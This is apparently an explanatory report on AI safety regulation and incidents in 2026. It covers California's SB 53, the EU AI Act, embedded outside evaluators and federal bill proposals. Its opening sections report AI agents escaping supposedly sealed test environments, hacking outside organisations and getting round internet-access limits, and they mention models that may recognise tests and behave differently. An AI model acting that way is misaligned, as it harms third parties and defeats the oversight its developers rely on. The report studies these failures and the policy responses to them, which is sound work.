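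Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, and it reported a fourth incident in September. The models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents resulted from misconfigured tests, not misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim. The cause matters because a company can fix a badly sealed test environment in days, but a model inclined to break into other people's systems might do so elsewhere.

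Nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents have occurred. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website. California's attorney general alleged in a November lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control, but no court has yet ruled on that claim. Companies disclose incidents most reliably when the victim would have made them public anyway, so there are probably more incidents than the known ones.

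In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in a training run got round the company's limits on internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models could use tools. Later that month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

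These decisions are evidence for voluntary restraint. OpenAI gave up a release while competitors were launching models, and no statute is known to have forced it to. But the restraint came after agents had broken into other people's systems, and the September escape happened only 23 days after the hold on OpenAI's largest run ended. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

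As a precaution, Anthropic later postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and was moving over 100 more employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

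Amodei argued that six weeks was substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Giving up that much time is a considerable concession for a company that had dropped its pledge to pause partly because of competitors. It suggests that a developer can slow down alone for a short time, even if it will not promise to. It does not show that Anthropic would stop for a year if its safeguards required it.

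This restraint also may not have been purely voluntary. By the time of Anthropic's postponement, federal regulators had opened an inquiry into the leading AI companies and California had sued OpenAI. The forestalling model predicts more caution under this kind of pressure. Without a comparable period in which the companies faced no threats, observers cannot separate the companies' own concern for safety from their concern about what governments would do.

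In one case, a government overruled a company's judgement. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, from general release. In June 2026 it released a successor, Fable 5, with safeguards it considered adequate. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 within days, citing national security.

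### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies during training. It has an interest in this conclusion because it sells AI monitoring tools and now does this work, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

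On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that during negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

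Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
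|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team that OpenAI must approve, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; employees whom OpenAI has approved | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
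| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may publicly question | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

Anthropic has largely carried out its pledge with METR, but not yet with other evaluators. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has narrower access than METR and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, the consulting company, is a more doubtful choice as an independent evaluator because Anthropic pays for its work directly and the two already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

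OpenAI has so far done less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired from its safety staff, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to drop it quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

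Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short. He notes that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House accord of September and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

The ban on publishing results about internal models may be the most important restriction on Transluce. If a model that OpenAI never released had a dangerous tendency, the public would not learn of it from Transluce, even though the model could still break into outside systems. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report which access requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

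Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to describe the limits on its assessment. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can prove it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These provisions make it harder for a company to present a restricted assessment as a full one, which was easy when the company wrote the only account, but they do not give evaluators more evidence.

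Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

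## The first AI safety statutes and their early record

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and turned the voluntary safety framework into a legal duty. Fifteen months earlier, the state's governor had vetoed a much stricter bill. New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted comparable duties.

### The bill that failed

The California Legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.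 Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use the models. But he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025), he wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

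Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers know the most about their own models, so the state should draw on that knowledge, but outsiders need enough information to check their claims.

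The experts supported this approach with historical analogies. For decades, tobacco companies hid their own evidence that smoking was harmful from the public. Oil companies' scientists had predicted global warming early and fairly accurately. Early design decisions made the internet hard to secure. The first two examples are good arguments for making companies disclose what they know and for protecting employees who speak out. They are weaker evidence that disclosure is enough, because governments eventually restricted tobacco sales and advertising as well.

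SB 53, also by Wiener, followed in 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls it much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". It dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, its compulsory audits and its shutdown requirement. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions by regulation, but the final version only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the Legislature.

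### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of the operations needed is six times the model's parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold, while one with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵, well below it. Operations used in later fine-tuning count towards the total.

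The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The Legislature kept a threshold based on size even though Newsom had objected to the one in SB 1047. In its findings, it acknowledged that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and require another law.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, which it can do in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

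The statutory text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of three things:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
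- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

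The whistleblower rules give the state another source of information. A developer may not silence or punish covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. This covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection mainly applies to employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department may notice a problem without having the same protection.

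Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. If such a company had promised an outside test that would delay a release at a cost of $20 million, skipping the test would be cheaper even if the state were certain to detect the breach. The company might still run the test to protect its reputation or avoid other lawsuits.

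SB 53 leaves the most important safety decisions to the developer. Suppose one company applies strict safeguards once a model can help a biology graduate make a pathogen, and another waits until a model can guide someone with no training through every step. Both can comply, because the act requires each company to describe how it sets its thresholds but does not prescribe them. Companies must also describe how they use outside evaluators, but the act does not require them to use any.

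### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest provisions in much the same way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended act drops the prohibition and lowers the penalties. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and California has no equivalent office.

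In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state Senate had passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure to verification.

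The European Union's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must also test them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Because the statute itself imposes the duty to mitigate, a company cannot remove it by rewriting its framework.

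Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the act. Signatories must consider at least four risks from their most capable models: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk but must explain them to the Commission's AI Office. They must also use outside evaluators, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

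| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, defined much as in California | Large developers, defined much as in California | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations |
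| Who sets the safety standard | The developer | The developer | The developer | The statute in outline, a code in more detail, the provider for acceptable risk |
| Who checks | The attorney general, after a tip or suspicion | A state office and the attorney general | An independent auditor that the developer retains, and the state | The Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for first reports under the code |
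| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalty, with a separate maximum for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum European penalty would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. California's attorney general would have to ask a court to order such a restriction or withdrawal.

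The American statutes may still matter beyond their states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three acts a de facto national standard, because companies release the same models throughout the country. For companies that operate in all three states, the Illinois audit will in practice be a national requirement unless Congress overrides it.

In Illinois, as under Gujarat's old audit system, the company being audited hires the auditor, which is a weakness. Illinois does require auditors to be independent and sets rules on their access to information and on publishing results, which should make a dishonest audit harder. A second weakness is that a compliance audit does not have to determine whether the developer's thresholds are low enough.

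### Rules for auditors without a duty to hire one

California moved towards outside checks in September 2026 by regulating the auditors first. AB 1405 will make it illegal from January 2029 to sell or conduct a covered AI audit in the state without registering, according to Mondaq. A covered audit assesses whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law.

Auditors may not check their own earlier work or take on a client if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They may not staff an audit with anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the client within the past 12 months. Each audit report must describe its limitations, any deficiencies and how to correct them, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years. The state can remove violators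 from the register.

SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation. To qualify, an auditor must show the state that it can assess AI risks and choose suitable methods. It must then report regularly on its methods and any funding that could affect its independence.

Neither law requires a developer to commission an audit, but SB 813 offers a modest incentive. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, the fact that it was audited under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is much weaker than a safe harbour that removes liability. A cautious company may still find an audit worthwhile, but one that expects bad results can skip it to avoid having them in writing. If such companies do so, the audits will mostly cover the companies that need them least.

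Regulating auditors before requiring audits has some advantages. If a state required audits immediately, there might be too few qualified auditors, and companies could hire whoever was available. On 18 September, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up the work, with standards for verification organisations due by May 2027. He also asked for advice on placing auditors inside AI companies and on ways to shut down a dangerous model.

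### The first year

The clearest effect of SB 53 is that large developers must now have safety frameworks. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law in December 2025 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This lets it promise more in the voluntary policy than it is legally bound to do, so a safety promise from a company subject to SB 53 is not necessarily enforceable.

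The incident record is mostly not public. SB 53 exempts individual reports from the state's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Secrecy protects information that attackers could use, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether a low number of reports would mean that few incidents happened, companies failed to report them, or the legal definition excluded them.

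The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes theft of model weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The other two categories are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. Deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems, may not qualify as an incident under the statute. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and no reported damage came close to $1 billion, so the answer depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much this increased the risk of a catastrophe. The agents were taking a test meant to measure hacking ability, so the exception for tests that deliberately provoke deception may not apply. OpenAI announced its agents'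 likely role a day after discovering it, well within the statute's usual 15-day limit.

The first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as reaching the "High" level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework required against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that its evidence did not show that this model could. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

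Neither a court nor the attorney general has publicly ruled on the claim, so it remains unproven. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failures to follow a framework, so a company that honestly misread its own framework might still have violated the law. A judge would first have to decide what OpenAI's wording required. A company that writes its own rule has an advantage in that argument, and vague wording increases the advantage. The law may therefore discourage companies from making precise promises, which are easier to enforce.

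California's first major lawsuit over AI agents relies on older laws. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) reported a subpoena in late September. He sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings its claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

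Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and ignored signs that agents had already escaped the test environment. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI developer has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

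The case is evidence that a company can face legal consequences for misleading people about keeping its voluntary promises, even without an AI statute. It also suggests that SB 53's reporting duties did not give the state all the information it needed. Attorney General Bonta was still trying to obtain a full list of incidents more than ten months after the act took effect. He complains that OpenAI refused to provide details of all its known incidents and answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

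A year earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this kind of difficulty. The group, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, pointed out that the act provided no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The main public evidence about the 2026 incidents did come from a victim, the companies' disclosures, outside investigators OpenAI had invited, and the attorney general's inquiries.

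European enforcement has an even shorter record. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until a year later. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance.

### A floor in substance or only in form?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, presents the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". A government that regulates AI too early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that legislators can use in writing later laws, so its defenders can reasonably say that critics are judging it by a standard it was never meant to meet.

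Some of the authors have close ties to the law and the companies it covers. Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 expert group and now works for Anthropic, and another author now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. Ziosi and colleagues nevertheless identify serious gaps. They think the state must become better able to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that improves itself. They also leave open how detailed a framework should be, which is an important question because a regulator cannot easily enforce a framework that commits a company to almost nothing.

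Parts of SB 53 set a statutory floor. A large developer must publish a framework, and it may not conceal an incident that meets the definition or punish a covered employee for reporting a danger. These duties apply even to companies that never made a voluntary promise. Z.ai and Mistral each promised in Seoul to publish a framework and missed the deadline without legal penalty, but a large developer that failed to publish one under SB 53 could be fined.

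Unlike the US rules on mine roof plans, SB 53 neither sets a minimum level of safety nor requires a regulator to approve the plan. A developer that ignores a strict threshold in its plan can break the law, but it can comply by raising the threshold and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The act did not require such a pledge. If a company had included one in its legally binding framework, the act would still let the company remove it, as long as it explained the change.

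The duty to follow one's own plan is therefore a substantive floor for openness but a largely formal one for safety. It can still have some effect on safety, because a company that has to publish its thresholds may choose better ones to avoid criticism, and employees can check whether the company does what it wrote. Most of the surveyed Massachusetts facilities voluntarily carried out at least part of their toxic-chemical plans, but those changes could save them money, whereas delaying a powerful AI model usually costs money.

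The European duties come closer to a substantive floor. A provider must mitigate systemic risk whatever its own framework contains, and the AI Office can judge whether it has done enough. But the act does not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, and the office needs enough expertise to challenge a company's assessment. The Commission's first contested decisions will be better evidence of how strict this floor is than the wording of the act.

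### California's proposal for state standards

On 18 November 2026, California proposed setting baseline standards for AI safety and security itself instead of letting developers choose their own. Independent organisations would test whether companies met the standards during training, development and release. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations with four outside experts, and the Governor of California announced them in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

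The verification organisations would need a licence, which they could lose if they lacked independence or expertise. They would turn the state's standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also consider assigning auditors itself, instead of letting companies hire them. This resembles the random assignment in Gujarat's successful audit reform. A METR employee had told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

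Other recommendations address weaknesses in SB 53. They would shorten the usual deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and widen the range of incidents that companies must report. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the use of AI systems to design their successors.

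The state could also order a company to stop a model immediately if officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the order would apply while a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

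A shutdown order would be most useful for a model that runs only on computers the developer controls. It would do much less if thieves had copied the weights or the company had released them publicly. Officials would also need to understand the evidence within hours, which is difficult if most of the experts work at the company whose model they want to stop. The proposal would therefore require developers to show in advance that they could shut a model down.

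SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, already contained several of these ideas. It also required outside audits and the ability to shut down a model, and it set a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53. The ideas returned after the attacks of 2026, which fits the pattern of a sudden event reviving an existing proposal. But the new plan would give the state more direct power over standards and emergencies than SB 1047 would have.

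The recommendations have no legal force unless the Legislature enacts them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

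## The dispute over a federal safety floor for AI in the United States

The future of California's proposed standards depends partly on Congress, which can override state law. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no safety statute for frontier AI, but its members had introduced several bills. OpenAI, Anthropic and a coalition of campaign groups had each asked for binding rules of some kind.

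### What each proposal would require

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have written the most detailed bipartisan bill. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which included a part on frontier developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft also dealt with jobs, AI literacy and international standards. In July they introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

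The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as California's SB 53 does. Every developer of such a model would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model. A developer would also need a safety framework and a yearly outside audit if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. Companies in the top tier, which starts at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue, would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

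The bill is stricter than SB 53. A Commerce official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, instead of leaving developers to set their own standards. Any loss of control over a model would count as a critical incident, even if nobody was hurt, so the definition would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Fines could reach $1 million per day for each violation.

The verification organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A hypothetical model with expected benefits of $100 billion and a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $20 billion, even if the people who benefit are not the people at risk. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.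 Gujarat's old auditors had no such reason to report bad news. But the developer would still hire the verifier, and the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

OpenAI published its own list of demands on 9 September. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the company wants common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents. Developers would also have to monitor models for misalignment, give prompt written notice when a model bypassed security controls, and test each model's alignment before deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a fuller framework, which OpenAI had published in June, specified the preemption of state law in far more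 detail than the tests, the thresholds or the assessing bodies.

Anthropic's position has varied. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models. The draft bill the company later shared with members of Congress would give the government much less power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

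On 30 November, Amodei published an outline that went much further. Its main elements, according to Common Dreams, are risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, independent testing, evaluators working inside companies, and safety thresholds that a developer must meet before proceeding. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Under the outline, the government could block training and internal use as well as release.

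Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the outline but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was the weaker draft. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong legislation in practice. Bullock proposed writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company backs it, which is a fair test even though Anthropic had supported some state transparency laws.

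Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Their bill, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve.

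The ban's scope would depend heavily on how the bill defines the prohibited systems. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. Existing models have done both, so the bill might prohibit some of them unless a system must meet several criteria at once.

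On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked Senate leaders for safety standards that government would write and enforce. They wanted independent audits to be compulsory and states to remain free to add stricter rules.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Testing before release | Power to block a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Risk assessments under the framework; licensed verifiers for the largest | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
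| OpenAI's September list | Frontier developers | Compulsory alignment tests | Models would have to pass the tests | States set a baseline for Congress to adopt |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | Compulsory tests; registered evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Overrides some state laws on the same subjects |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier developers | By government or licensed bodies | Government, including over training and internal use | States "largely free" to be stricter |
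| Sanders–Casar bill | Anyone developing advanced AI | Federal review | Approval needed; superintelligence banned | Not addressed in the sponsors' summary |
| Coalition letter | Advanced AI developers | Compulsory independent evaluation | Left to government's standards | States may be stricter |

Bipartisan pairs of lawmakers in Congress have also proposed narrower bills. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes one from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Another, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.

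### The White House accord and the case for self-policing

President Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June he signed an executive order that invites developers to share models with the government before release. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days for its review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the signed version cut this to 30 days after industry objected. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had cancelled the first signing because he did not want to do anything that might "get in the way of" America's lead over China.

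On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes its main terms as voluntary safety assessments by internal and external auditors. The accord also left open the possibility of later regulation. The agency reported at the time of the signing that each company would have a board committee for the assessments and that Trump would appoint someone to oversee the accord. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

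The accord names an external auditor, which the White House commitments of 2023 did not, so outsiders may find compliance easier to check. A company that ignores the accord still risks only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. The company can also drop its promise at any time, which makes the accord a weak way to forestall a law.

Trump argues that the government does not need a new statute because it already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The Commerce Department's order suspending Anthropic's Fable 5 in June partly supports him. But such an order applies to one model after officials have become worried about it, and does not set testing or incident-reporting requirements for other developers. Trump has also dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax", and in September he told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence",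 according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

### Competition, evidence and influence

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, says AI companies can "self-police" and that a moratorium would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. His objection is strongest against the Sanders–Casar pause, which has no fixed end. It is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which would not delay development, or a duty to protect model weights, which would make it harder for Chinese competitors to steal them.

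Amodei's waiting period falls between these extremes. If American developers led by nine months and produced two generations of models a year, a 90-day wait before each generation would use up about six months of the lead in the first year, assuming Chinese developers kept their pace and the waiting time was otherwise wasted. A 60-day wait would use up about four. Amodei opposes a full pause because he accepts that authoritarian states must not be first to build the most powerful AI. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks development would accelerate dangerously even with Amodei's waiting periods. Sanders and Casar would pursue international agreements and export controls, and Baird (2026) argues in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that China has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. If either agreements or export controls worked, a delay would use up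 less of the lead, but neither has yet produced a verified slowdown.

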